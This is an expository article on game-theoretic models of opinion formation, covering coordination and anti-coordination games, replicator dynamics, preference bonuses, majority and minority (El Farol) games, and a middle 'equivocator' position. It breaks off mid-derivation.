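# Coordination games as models of opinion: what happens when people gain from agreeing and when they gain from differing

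## Two ways to turn a meeting of opinions into a game

Opinion dynamics is the study of how views spread through a group whose members talk to one another and change their minds. Researchers write down a rule for what happens when people meet, apply it many times, and look at which views survive. Some of these rules come from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. In a game-theoretic model of opinion, a person gains or loses from holding a view by an amount that depends on the views of the people she meets.

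The simplest models of this kind have two views, A and B, and assume either that both people in a meeting gain when their views match or that both gain when their views differ. These assumptions have opposite consequences for a large population, and a single meeting is enough to show why.

### One meeting, two tables

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that stands for how much a player likes an outcome. Let the players be Ana and Ben, and let each hold view A or view B. Suppose first that each earns 1 if the views match and 0 if they do not. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell:

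| Same-view payoffs | Ben holds A | Ben holds B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana holds A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ana holds B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now swap the ones and the zeros:

| Different-view payoffs | Ben holds A | Ben holds B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana holds A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ana holds B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ana's best response is the view that pays her most, given Ben's current view. In an equilibrium, each person's view is a best response to the other's, so nobody would gain by changing view alone. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in *Convention* (1969) that in an equilibrium "no one regrets his choice after he learns how the others chose."

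With same-view payoffs, (A, A) is an equilibrium because either player would drop from 1 to 0 by switching, and (B, B) is one for the same reason. The cells where the players hold different views are not equilibria, because either player could go from 0 to 1 by switching. With different-view payoffs, the same reasoning shows that the equilibria are the other two cells, (A, B) and (B, A).

Each game also has a third equilibrium, called a mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose at random. Suppose Ben holds A with probability *q*. With same-view payoffs, Ana earns *q* on average from holding A and 1 − *q* from holding B, and these are equal only at *q* = 1/2. If both players hold each view with probability one half, neither can do better by changing their own odds. With different-view payoffs, Ana earns 1 − *q* from A and *q* from B, so the mixed equilibrium is again at one half. In both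 games, each player earns 1/2 on average in the mixed equilibrium, compared with 1 in either of the others.

Both games have a mixed equilibrium at *q* = 1/2, but it is stable only with different-view payoffs. If *q* rises to 0.6, Ana's best response with same-view payoffs is A, which adds to the majority for A. With different-view payoffs her best response is B, which reduces that majority.

The even split is an accident of using ones and zeros. Write *a* for the payoff from holding A when the other person holds A, *c* for holding A against B, *d* for holding B against A, and *b* for holding B against B. People want to match if *a* > *d* and *b* > *c*, and want to differ if both inequalities point the other way. The economist Yann Bramoullé (2001), in *Complementarity and Social Networks*, gives the general form of the mixed equilibrium, in which each person holds A with probability

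*p* = (*b* − *c*) / [(*a* − *d*) + (*b* − *c*)].

In the matching game, *p* is also the confidence Ana needs before A becomes her better choice. In one of Lewis's tables, two people earn 3 each if both take the first action and 1 each if both take the second, but someone who takes the first action alone loses 26. The formula gives 27/30, so a person should take the first action only if she is more than 90 per cent sure that the other will, even though both would earn more if they both took it.

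A table can also give people a reason to differ without both of them gaining from it. In Bramoullé's example, two neighbouring cities each choose between cheap polluting power and expensive clean power. If one pollutes and the other does not, the polluter earns 4 and the clean city earns 1. If both are clean they earn 3 each, and if both pollute they earn nothing. Each city's best response is to do the opposite of its neighbour, but the clean city would much prefer that both were clean, which also gives the highest total. The different-view table above has no such conflict, because neither Ana nor Ben exploits the other when they differ.

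### Which meetings fit which table

Language is the standard example of same-view payoffs. Lewis points out that people care little which language they speak, as long as the people around them speak it too. The same is true of which side of the road to drive on or which technical standard to use. For different-view payoffs, Lewis gives the example of campers looking for firewood, who do best if no two of them search in the same direction. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Coevolution of Actions and Opinions in Networks of Coordinating and Anti-Coordinating Agents*, mention streets and lunch restaurants, which become less attractive as they fill up.

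Choices about clothing can fit either table. Lewis imagines party guests who each want to dress as the others do, whether in a tuxedo or a clown suit. Bramoullé imagines the heads of two rival companies who dislike each other and want to dress differently, one formally and one casually, and his payoffs are the same ones and zeros as in the second table. So which table applies depends on what the particular people gain from agreeing, not on the topic of their views.

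Economists call choices strategic complements if an option becomes more attractive to others when one person takes it up, and strategic substitutes if it becomes less attractive.

The names of the games are less settled. Bramoullé keeps "coordination game" for the first table and calls the second a "complementarity game" because the players take complementary roles. This label is confusing, since the choices in that game are strategic substitutes, not complements. In a later paper, *Network formation and anti-coordination games* (2004), Bramoullé, López-Pintado and colleagues use the now common name "anti-coordination game" for one in which a player's best response is an action unlike her partner's. Others use "coordination game" for both tables because in both, two people have to fit their choices together.

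Lewis went further and called the difference between the two kinds of equilibrium "spurious". His example is a telephone call that breaks off. The two speakers want one of them to call back and the other to wait, which looks like a game of differing. But if the options are described as "call back if and only if you made the original call" and "call back if and only if you did not", the speakers succeed by choosing the same option. Lewis argues that any combination of actions counts as uniform under some description.

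Relabelling can make the two games equivalent for a single pair, but it stops working when people carry their views from one meeting to the next. It needs a role that both people can recognise, such as who dialled, and two strangers discussing a tax proposal have no such role to determine who should be for it and who against. Also, three people who all talk to one another can all agree, but with only two views available they cannot all differ, because at least two of them must share one. Bramoullé assumes, as is usual in models of opinion, that each person makes one choice and keeps it with everybody she deals with. Under that assumption the two tables are different games, and relabelling cannot make them equivalent.

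### From conventions to opinions

The study of such games goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling and his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling asked people how they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many of his students chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. He also proposed ordering games along a spectrum from pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss, to pure coordination, where the players' interests coincide.

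Lewis used coordination games to explain how a group can have a convention that nobody ever agreed to. Roughly, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where some other regularity would have served as well. Critics have disputed nearly every clause of this definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) records. One criticism relevant to opinion is that the definition does not mention sanctions, though people often punish or distrust those who break a convention. Lewis thought sanctions would tend to follow once a convention existed. A model of opinion can count them as part of the payoff.

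The step from conventions to opinions came much later, largely from physicists. Di Mare and Latora (2007), in *Opinion Formation Models Based on Game Theory*, treated a discussion as a game between two people who can each keep or change their opinion. A player gains *a* if she converts the other person and loses *a* if she changes her own opinion. She gains *b* by keeping her opinion and loses *b* if the other keeps his. Keeping is then always the better choice, so nobody changes opinion. Adding the option to compromise does not change this. These first two games are pure conflict, at the far end of Schelling's spectrum.

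Opinions move only in the third version, where both people have an interest in agreeing because compromise brings each of them an extra payoff of 1/*d*, where *d* is the distance between their opinions. Meeting in the middle becomes an equilibrium if *d* is no more than 1/(*b* + *c*), where *c* is the satisfaction of drawing the other person to a middle position. Repeated over many random pairs, this game reproduces a well-known model by Deffuant and colleagues, in which people compromise only with those whose opinions are already close to their own.

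Cao and Li (2008) modelled opinions on networks with the battle of the sexes, a game with more shared interest. Two people want to meet but prefer different places. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, meeting at one restaurant gives Ana 2 and Ben 1, meeting at the other gives Ana 1 and Ben 2, and going to different restaurants gives both 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their favourite with probability 2/3 and gets 2/3 on average, less than the 1 they would get by meeting at the other's favourite. The game fits two colleagues who need to agree on a position but would each prefer their own.

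*An evolutionary game theory model of binary opinion formation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2010) includes both motives. Ordinary people, who tend to seek agreement, play cooperative games, while contrarians play minority games, which reward those on the less popular side. *Impact of Preference and Equivocators on Opinion Dynamics with Evolutionary Game Framework* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2015) presents the two structures side by side in their simplest form. Its BSO model ("benefit from holding the same opinion") is the first table above, and its BDO model is the second. Deng, Wang and colleagues call both coordination games.

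### What the payoffs stand for, and whether views have payoffs

When two people gain from holding the same view, the payoff can be approval, or avoiding the embarrassment that Lewis's party guest fears. It can also be practical, since two people who agree on how a project should go waste less time arguing about it. When they gain from holding different views, the payoff can be distinctiveness, as for Bramoullé's nonconformists, or the benefit of covering different ground, as when a country that makes manufactured goods trades with one that sells raw materials.

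One objection is that people hold views because they think them true, not for the payoffs. Someone who professed a belief for its payoff would hardly count as believing it. Di Mare and Latora partly concede this. They assume that players choose rationally and predict one another correctly, but say that real interactions do not in general fit this assumption.

The usual reply is that the model doesn't require anyone to choose a view for its payoff. Deng and colleagues treat the two views like competing species. They use the replicator equation, in which a view's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. People don't have to be rational for this to work. They only have to keep or copy rewarded views more often than unrewarded ones, and they can hold those views sincerely. Someone whose opinion gets a cold reception at work may voice it less and think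 about it less, and newcomers will hear it less often.

This answers the objection that the model makes people into cynics. It leaves open how strongly reward affects people compared with evidence, and the effect of reward is probably weak on questions they can check for themselves. The different-view table has a further problem, because people may not want their opinions to differ even when they want their actions to. Liang and colleagues give each person both an action and an opinion, and they let actions repel one another while opinions only attract. They cite empirical work that finds little sign of people moving away from the opinions they hear. For example, two friends can agree about which restaurant is better and still go to the other one to avoid the queue. Different-view payoffs therefore seem to suit tastes, public stances and practical choices better than beliefs about facts.

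### Averaging as a game

The best-known model of opinion seems to have no game in it. In the French-DeGroot model an opinion is a number, for instance a position on a political spectrum, and at each step everyone moves to a weighted average of her neighbours' numbers. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, showed that averaging of this sort is a best response. Suppose that holding opinion *z* costs a person

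Σ *w*ⱼ (*z* − *z*ⱼ)²,

where *z*ⱼ is the opinion of neighbour *j* and *w*ⱼ the weight she gives to that neighbour. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ *w*ⱼ (*z* − *z*ⱼ) = 0, so the cheapest opinion is the weighted average. With three equally weighted neighbours at 0, 0 and 0.9, the average is 0.3 and the cost there is 0.54. Staying at 0 would cost 0.81.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and consensus analysis of a class of best-response opinion dynamics*, replace the square with a general exponent, which changes the best response. At an exponent of 1, the best response is the weighted median. For these three neighbours that is 0, so the person sides with the two neighbours at 0 and ignores the outlier. Below 1, opinions may never settle.

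The game can also include people who believe their own views are true. Bindel and colleagues add a term (*z* − *s*)², where *s* is an inner opinion that never changes, so each person is penalised for departing from it as well as for disagreeing with others. The population then generally stops short of consensus. Suppose three people in a line have inner opinions 0, 1/2 and 1, and each is influenced only by those next to them. They settle at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, with a total penalty of 3/8. The total would fall to 1/3 if the outer two moved to 1/3 and 2/3, but neither gains by moving that far alone. When influence runs equally in both directions, the total penalty when people each minimise their own is at most 9/8 of the lowest possible total, the ratio in this example.

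Averaging is closely related to the first table. If people can only take positions 0 and 1, the squared distance between two people is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. Minimising disagreement is then the same as maximising same-view payoffs, and the best response is to join the weighted majority of one's neighbours. If people instead gain from squared distance, as they would with different-view payoffs, and can take any position from 0 to 1, the best response is always one of the two ends. For example, a person whose neighbours are at 0, 0 and 0.9 goes to 1.

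## Theory: two views in a large, well-mixed population

The payoff tables cover a single meeting. To describe a whole population, a model also needs rules for who meets whom and how people change their minds. The simplest rule for meetings is a well-mixed population, in which anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else. If the population is also very large, chance effects average out, and one number can describe the state of opinion, the share *x* of people who hold A.

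That number determines each view's average payoff, just as Ben's odds determined Ana's. With same-view payoffs, A's average payoff is *x* and B's is 1 − *x*. With different-view payoffs, A's is 1 − *x* and B's is *x*.

### From copying to an equation

Suppose people revise their views by copying. Now and then, each person compares her average payoff with that of someone she picks at random. If he does better, she adopts his view with a probability equal to the difference between their payoffs. Otherwise she keeps her own.

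Write *u* for the average payoff of A and *v* for that of B. Take a short stretch of time in which a small fraction *h* of the population reconsiders, and suppose that A currently pays more. People who hold A then have no reason to switch. People who hold B make up 1 − *x* of those who reconsider. Each of them compares herself with an A-holder with probability *x*, and then switches with probability *u* − *v*. So the share of A grows by

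*h* · (1 − *x*) · *x* · (*u* − *v*).

If B pays more, people move the other way, and the same expression, now negative, gives the loss. Dividing by *h* and letting the stretch of time shrink gives

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*u* − *v*).

This is the replicator equation for two views. It is usually stated in an equivalent form, in which the relative growth rate of a view's share is proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the average. The average payoff is *xu* + (1 − *x*)*v*, so A's payoff exceeds it by (1 − *x*)(*u* − *v*), and multiplying by *x* gives the right-hand side above. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) reflects how often holders of different views compare themselves with each other. It is close to zero when one view is rare, so a new view spreads slowly at first even if its payoff is high.

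*On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) presents this derivation alongside two others. In the biological one, each type has offspring at a rate equal to its payoff. In the one from learning theory, the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its total payoff so far. With small steps, all three lead to the same equation, so accepting it doesn't require believing that people deliberately copy those who do well.

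### Consensus or an even split

With same-view payoffs, *u* − *v* = *x* − (1 − *x*), and the equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2*x* − 1).

With different-view payoffs, *u* − *v* = (1 − *x*) − *x*, and it becomes

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 2*x*).

The share of A changes at the same rate under same-view and different-view payoffs, but in opposite directions. If 60 per cent hold A, its share rises by about 5 percentage points per unit of time with same-view payoffs (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048) and falls by as much with different-view payoffs. A unit of time is the time in which each person reconsiders once, on average.

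A rest point is a share at which d*x*/d*t* is zero. Both equations have rest points at 0, 1/2 and 1. As in a single meeting, a small move away from 1/2 grows with same-view payoffs and shrinks with different-view payoffs. In general, a small disturbance dies away if the slope of the right-hand side at the rest point is negative and grows if it is positive. For same-view payoffs the slope is −6*x*² + 6*x* − 1, which equals −1 at both ends and +1/2 in the middle. For different-view payoffs the signs are reversed.

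A population with same-view payoffs reaches consensus on whichever view had the initial majority. The size of that majority affects only how long consensus takes. Solving the equation shows that a view that starts at 60 per cent needs about 6.4 units of time to reach 99 per cent, and one that starts at 51 per cent needs about 11. A population with different-view payoffs ends at 50:50 wherever it started, provided that somebody holds each view. It follows the same path in reverse, taking about 11 units to go from 99 per cent to 51.

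The condition that somebody holds each view is needed because people change views by copying. If everyone holds A, nobody can copy B, so the share holding A stays at 1 even when people would gain from differing. This consensus is fragile, since a single dissenter would earn 1 at every meeting while the others earned almost nothing. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, call copying rules "non-innovative". People who work out their own best response can bring back a view that has disappeared.

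### A preference for one view

People often have some reason to favour a view whoever they are talking to. Deng and colleagues mention social prestige and media pressure. They model this with a preference bonus δ between 0 and 1, which every holder of A receives in every meeting, whether or not the views match. The payoff difference grows by δ in both models:

same-view payoffs: d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2*x* − 1 + δ)

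different-view payoffs: d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 + δ − 2*x*)

Setting the last bracket to zero gives a middle rest point. With same-view payoffs, this point is (1 − δ)/2 and is unstable, which makes it a tipping share. A spreads to everyone if it starts above that share and dies out if it starts below. With different-view payoffs, the point is (1 + δ)/2 and is stable, so the two views coexist at that share.

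With δ = 0.2 and same-view payoffs, A now wins if it starts above 40 per cent. At exactly 40 per cent, a holder of A earns 0.4 from matching plus the bonus of 0.2, and a holder of B earns 0.6 from matching, so neither does better. With different-view payoffs, the population settles at 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B, where holders of both views again earn 0.6.

A bonus for A therefore shifts the final shares when payoffs reward different views, but only changes A's chance of winning when they reward the same view. With same-view payoffs, the population can still end up entirely on B, so that nobody receives the bonus. But even a temporary bonus can have a permanent effect in this model. Suppose A starts at 45 per cent, where it would normally lose. A campaign that gives it a bonus of 0.2 lifts it past 50 per cent in about 1.4 units of time, and A then goes on to win even if the campaign stops.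 With different-view payoffs, the same campaign lifts A towards 60 per cent, but its share falls back to 50 per cent after the campaign stops.

Once δ reaches 1, any trace of A spreads to everyone, whether people gain from agreeing or from differing. The tipping share falls to 0 and the coexistence share rises to 1, because a holder of A earns at least 1 from every meeting and a holder of B earns at most 1. A move to consensus therefore doesn't show that people gain from agreeing, since one view may be much more attractive.

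### The general condition

The same steps work for any two-by-two table. In the earlier notation, A pays *a* against A and *c* against B, while B pays *d* against A and *b* against B. Then

*u* − *v* = (*a* − *d*)*x* − (*b* − *c*)(1 − *x*),

which is zero when *x* equals the probability *p* in Bramoullé's formula for the mixed equilibrium. In a population that number is a share of people instead of one person's odds, written *x** below. Traulsen and Hauert list the possible outcomes, which depend only on the signs of *a* − *d* and *b* − *c*:

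| Payoffs | What happens to the shares |
| --- | --- |
| *a* > *d* and *b* > *c* | Consensus: on A from above *x**, on B from below |
| *a* < *d* and *b* < *c* | Coexistence, with A at *x** |
| *a* > *d* and *b* < *c* | A takes over from any start |
| *a* < *d* and *b* > *c* | B takes over from any start |

If both differences are zero, the views pay the same and the shares stay where they are.

A population does not always settle on the action with the larger reward. In Lewis's example, where someone who takes the better action alone loses 26, a person needs to be 90 per cent confident that the other will take it before doing the same. In a large population, the better action therefore spreads only if more than 90 per cent already take it. If 85 per cent do, the population will move to the worse action. Game theorists call the action that takes over from the wider range of starting points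 risk-dominant.

There is at most one tipping or coexistence share between 0 and 1 because the payoffs change linearly with *x*. *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (2026) adds nonlinear terms to the payoffs, for instance to represent crowding. A coordination game can then have a stable mixture as well as the two consensus states, and the starting share determines which of the three the population reaches. An anti-coordination game still has a single mixture, which the population approaches from any starting point.

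Mixtures can also last under same-view payoffs if people differ in their preferences. Suppose half the population gets a bonus of 0.6 for holding A and the other half gets the same bonus for holding B. Someone in the first half does best with A as long as at least 20 per cent of the others hold it, and someone in the second half only if at least 80 per cent do. If everyone starts with her preferred view, A has 50 per cent and nobody gains by switching, even though everybody likes to match. *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2023) analyses such cases in general, assuming that people revise their views one at a time by best response. A large population of people who like to match, each with her own threshold, can have several stable states, whereas one whose members all like to differ has exactly one and reaches it from any start.

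### How well off people are

With same-view payoffs, the average payoff is the chance that two random people agree, *x*² + (1 − *x*)², which is 1 at consensus and 1/2 at an even split. With different-view payoffs, it is the chance that they differ, 2*x*(1 − *x*). This is at most 1/2, reached at an even split, where half of all meetings are between people who agree and so gain nothing. Everyone could earn 1 at that split if holders of A met only holders of B, but in a well-mixed population people meet at random.

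In both models the average payoff rises until the population reaches the stable state, at a rate of 2*x*(1 − *x*)(2*x* − 1)². The two people in a meeting always earn the same, so someone who switches views for her own benefit also raises the average payoff of the people she meets.

This no longer holds when payoffs are unequal. In Bramoullé's example of cities that choose between polluting and clean power, the average payoff is 3 − *x* − 2*x*² when a share *x* pollute. The rule still leads to coexistence at *x** = 1/2, where the average is 2, even though it is close to 3 when nearly all the cities are clean.

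A preference bonus has a similar but milder effect. With different-view payoffs and δ = 0.2, the average payoff is highest, at 0.605, when 55 per cent hold A. But people keep switching to A until 60 per cent hold it and the average is 0.6, because each person who switches gains the bonus and ignores the matches she spoils for others.

### When everyone revises at once

The replicator equation assumes that the population changes in small steps. Suppose instead that 100 people have different-view payoffs, 60 of them hold A, and all 100 choose their best response at the same moment. Most of the others hold A, so everyone chooses B. Then all the others hold B, so everyone chooses A, and the population keeps alternating. From the first switch on, everyone agrees, so nobody earns anything.

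If the same people revise one at a time, the problem disappears. The first A-holder to reconsider sees 59 others with A and 40 with B, and moves to B. Others follow until, after ten switches in all, 50 people hold each view. An A-holder then sees 49 others with A and 50 with B, so she stays, and a B-holder stays for the same reason.

Between these extremes, suppose that a fraction *r* of a large population reconsiders in each round and everyone who does takes their best response. The share of A then ends up alternating between 1/(2 − *r*) and (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*). The swings shrink smoothly as *r* falls, from 100 and 0 per cent when everyone reconsiders to 67 and 33 per cent when half do, and 53 and 47 per cent when a tenth do.

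Ramazi and Roohi (2022), in *Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators*, report that a network whose members all like to match, or all like to differ, always comes to rest if they revise their choices one at a time. If they all revise at once, the network either comes to rest or ends up alternating between two states. *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems* (2023) adds that under simultaneous revision the network reaches its final state or cycle within a number of rounds proportional to its number of links.

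When everyone revises at once, people who like to match can also get caught in a cycle, but only if they start evenly split. If exactly 50 of 100 people hold A, each A-holder sees 49 others with A and 50 with B, and each B-holder sees the reverse, so everyone switches in every round. If 60 hold A, everyone holds A after one round.

Copying changes the population more gradually than best response because people switch only in proportion to the payoff gap, but it can also overshoot. Let *h* now be the average number of times people reconsider before they find out the new payoffs. For the different-view table, the results of Falniowski and Mertikopoulos imply that the even split is stable if *h* is at most 4. Above that the population overshoots, and for large enough *h* the shares become chaotic, so two populations that start almost alike keep drifting apart and coming close again forever.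 In the learning model the even split also becomes unstable above 4, and the population alternates between two shares on either side of one half. If the two views have unequal payoffs, for instance because of a preference bonus, large steps in the learning model lead to chaos. The biological model converges for steps of any size.

So gaining from differing does not by itself guarantee that the two views will coexist at steady shares. It does if people react gradually or at different times. This seems to describe most opinions fairly well, since few people reconsider a political view several times between polls, but it is a worse description of commuters who all hear the same traffic report.

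### From pairs to groups: the majority game

Soares and Fontanari (2024), in *N-player game formulation of the majority-vote model of opinion dynamics*, extend same-view payoffs to discussion groups of *N* randomly chosen people. The majority in each group wins and the minority loses. They consider even group sizes, where ties are possible, and in a tie the A side wins with probability κ and the B side with probability 1 − κ. After the discussion, a person who lost looks at a random member of the population, who was in a separate group, and adopts that member's view if that member won.

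People don't need to know average payoffs here. Let *u* and *v* now be the chances of winning with A and with B. When a B-holder compares herself with an A-holder, she switches if she lost and he won, which has probability *u*(1 − *v*). An A-holder who compares himself with a B-holder switches with probability *v*(1 − *u*). The difference is *u* − *v*, so a large population again follows the replicator equation.

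Without bias (κ = 1/2), the tipping share is 1/2 for every group size, but the more common view has a bigger advantage in larger groups. When 60 per cent of people hold A, a holder of A wins 80 per cent of the time in pairs and a holder of B wins 70 per cent. In groups of four, they win 79 and 57 per cent of the time, so the gap more than doubles and the population reaches consensus sooner.

With bias, the tipping share in pairs is 1 − κ, so a κ of 0.6 gives a tipping share of 0.4, the same as a preference bonus of 0.2. In groups of four, the same κ gives a tipping share of about 0.47. In large groups, ties are so rare that bias has little effect.

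Soares and Fontanari compare their game with an older model by the physicist Serge Galam, in which the whole minority of a discussion group adopts the majority view at once. For groups of two, Galam's rule gives a new share of *x*² + 2κ*x*(1 − *x*), which exceeds *x* whenever κ is above 1/2. With κ = 0.6, a view that starts at 30 per cent always wins under Galam's rule but always loses in the game, where the tipping share is 40 per cent. Both models reward the majority and break ties in the same way, so they differ only in how people change their minds.

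The contrast is sharper when some people never change their minds. In Galam's model their share is fixed. In the game, Soares and Fontanari give them the winning payoff whatever their group thinks, so others copy them and become inflexible too. If all the inflexible people hold A, view B disappears, even when only 10 per cent were inflexible at the start. If there are inflexible people on both sides, only they remain, and the population is polarised although everyone else gained from agreeing. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that inflexible people always get the winning payoff and that others can become inflexible by copying them. If being outnumbered lowered their payoff as much as anyone else's, they would have no advantage for others to copy.

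### The El Farol bar and the minority game

Different-view payoffs also have a group version. In the best-known example, from *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. People can't consult each other and know only past attendance. The incentive is the same as with different-view payoffs and a preference bonus of 0.2, where A is the better choice if fewer than 60 per cent hold it.

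Arthur argued that no forecast can be right if everyone shares it. If everyone expects a quiet night, they all go to the bar, and if everyone expects a crowd, nobody goes. This is simultaneous best response again, so the bar alternates between packed and empty.

He therefore gave each simulated person their own handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance converged to 60 in every experiment, though the weekly numbers and the rules in use kept changing. Arthur argued that errors correct themselves, because if 70 per cent of the rules in use forecast a crowd, only about 30 people come, which favours the rules that forecast low numbers. So the coexistence share holds on average even though everyone decides at the same time, because people no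 longer all react in the same way.

Attendance can average 60 even when the outcome is unfair or inefficient. In *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) assume that people gain from going when the bar is not too full, lose from going when it is, and get zero for staying at home. In one equilibrium, 60 people go every week and gain, while the other 40 never go. In another, everyone goes with the same probability. People choose at random only if going and staying have the same average payoff, and staying gives zero, so nobody gains on average. *AI-Farol* (2026) cites a proof that all equilibria of the original game are either unfair or inefficient, and a redesigned game in which several learning rules reach fair and efficient outcomes. Polenakis and colleagues let the bar adjust its prices. A higher price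 acts as a negative preference bonus because it makes going less attractive however many others go, so it lowers the coexistence share.

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) reduced the problem to a simple form, the minority game. An odd number *N* of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the smaller side win a point. At most (*N* − 1)/2 players can win, so the average gain is always below one half, as it is with different-view payoffs in pairs. If 101 players choose at random, the winning side averages between 46 and 47 members, out of a possible 50.

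In the simulations, each player remembers which side won in the last few rounds and has a few tables, each listing a choice for every possible history. She uses the table that would have done best so far. With 1,001 players, the number choosing a given side fluctuated around half the population, and the fluctuations were smaller when players remembered ten rounds than when they remembered six.

Kets (2007), in *The minority game*, explains why memory matters. A short memory allows only a few meaningfully different tables, so in a large population many players have similar ones. When such a table has a run of success, many players use it at once, choose the same side and lose. The winning side is then much smaller than if everyone had tossed a coin. With more memory, the players who follow a table roughly cancel out those who follow its opposite, and the population does better than chance.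 When each player has two tables, the population does best if the number of possible histories is about a third of the number of players. For 1,001 players, that is a memory of about eight rounds.

Two changes to the learning rule reduce the waste. Players in the standard version ignore the effect of their own choice, so the tables they are not using look better than they are. If players allow for this, they settle into a split as close to even as possible with an odd number of players. Herding also decreases if players use their best table most of the time instead of always. Kets describes this randomness as a brake on overreaction. Like gradual revision, it works because fewer people change sides together.

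## Theory: when a middle position is possible

Many people asked to choose between two views say they are undecided or partly agree with both. Deng and colleagues add such people to both games as a third type, the equivocator (E). Their example is a centrist voter who avoids taking a side because taking one feels risky.

They place the three positions on a line. A and B are a distance of 1 apart, and E lies between them, at distance 1 − *r* from A and *r* from B. The number *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar E is to A. At *r* = 0.5 the equivocator stands exactly halfway, and at *r* = 0.8 she leans towards A. With same-view payoffs, two people earn the similarity of their positions, which is 1 minus the distance. With different-view payoffs they earn the distance itself. Both people in a meeting earn the same, so each cell needs only one number:

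| Same-view payoffs | Meets A | Meets B | Meets E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds A | 1 | 0 | *r* |
| Holds B | 0 | 1 | 1 − *r* |
| Holds E | *r* | 1 − *r* | 1 |

| Different-view payoffs | Meets A | Meets B | Meets E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds A | 0 | 1 | 1 − *r* |
| Holds B | 1 | 0 | *r* |
| Holds E | 1 − *r* | *r* | 0 |

The population is again large and well-mixed, and each position's share follows the replicator equation.

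### When people gain from agreeing

With same-view payoffs, consensus on any of the three positions is stable. If everyone holds A, they all earn 1, while a lone equivocator would earn *r* and a lone B-holder nothing. Consensus on B or E is stable for the same reason. Three other rest points, each with two positions at 50 per cent and the third missing, are unstable. If only A and E are present, for instance, the more common position spreads to everyone, and *r* affects only how long this takes.

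Suppose *r* = 0.5 and 45 per cent hold A, 45 per cent hold B and 10 per cent are equivocators. An A-holder earns 0.45 from other A-holders and 0.05 from equivocators, for a total of 0.50, and a B-holder earns the same. An equivocator earns 0.225 from each side and 0.10 from other equivocators, for a total of 0.55. The share of equivocators therefore grows, reaching half the population after about 20 units of time and 99 per cent after about 32.

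This outcome needs the two sides to be almost exactly level. If A, B and E start with shares of 46, 44 and 10 per cent, E earns the most at first (0.55, against 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B). But A's lead over B reinforces itself and grows much faster than E's share. After about four units of time A earns more than E, and A goes on to win.

Numerical solutions of the equations show that the middle position, E, does well if it is already common, but a small group of equivocators is very unlikely to win over two large camps. Starting from 10 per cent, E wins only if the gap between A and B is below about 0.02 percentage points, or two people in a population of 10,000. Starting from 20 per cent, it can win if the gap is up to about 3 points, and starting from a third, up to about 19 points. Above one half, it always wins. If every combination of starting shares is equally likely, E wins about 39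 per cent of the time and A and B about 30 per cent each.

### When people gain from differing

With different-view payoffs, none of the three consensus states is stable. If everyone holds A, nobody earns anything, and anyone who switches views gains. A half-and-half mixture of A and E doesn't last either, because a newcomer with view B earns more than holders of either view. Deng and colleagues find one stable rest point, in which half the population holds A, half holds B, and nobody holds E.

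E might not disappear. A single equivocator in a population split evenly between A and B earns 1 − *r* from half her meetings and *r* from the other half. Her average is 1/2 for any value of *r*, the same as everyone else's.

The usual test of stability fails because of this tie. In the two-view models, the test used the slope of the equation at the rest point. With three positions there is one such number, an eigenvalue, for each independent direction in which the shares can move. A rest point is stable if all the eigenvalues are negative and unstable if any is positive. For a position that nobody holds, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) explain in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, the eigenvalue is the difference between what its first holder would earn and the population's average. For E that difference is zero, so the test can't determine whether the rest point is stable. Deng and colleagues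 refer to a textbook for such cases, but a short calculation is enough here.

Write *x*, *y* and *z* for the shares of A, B and E, and *u*, *v* and *w* for their average payoffs. From the second table,

*u* = *y* + (1 − *r*)*z*

*v* = *x* + *rz*

*w* = (1 − *r*)*x* + *ry*

Now compare E with the weighted geometric mean of the other two shares, *G* = *x*ʳ*y*¹⁻ʳ. A share's relative growth rate is its payoff minus the population's average. The relative growth rate of *G* is the weighted average of the rates for A and B, with weights *r* and 1 − *r*. In the ratio *z*/*G* the population's average cancels out, so the ratio grows at the rate

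*w* − *ru* − (1 − *r*)*v* = −2*r*(1 − *r*)*z*.

This is negative as long as anybody holds E, so equivocators always lose ground relative to the two sides taken together. This happens because two equivocators who meet earn nothing, while an A-holder or B-holder who meets an equivocator earns something. But the disadvantage is proportional to *z*, so it shrinks as equivocators become rare.

Once A and B are both close to one half, *G* hardly changes, and the equation becomes approximately d*z*/d*t* = −2*r*(1 − *r*)*z*². Its solution is

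*z* = 1 / [1/*z*₀ + 2*r*(1 − *r*)*t*],

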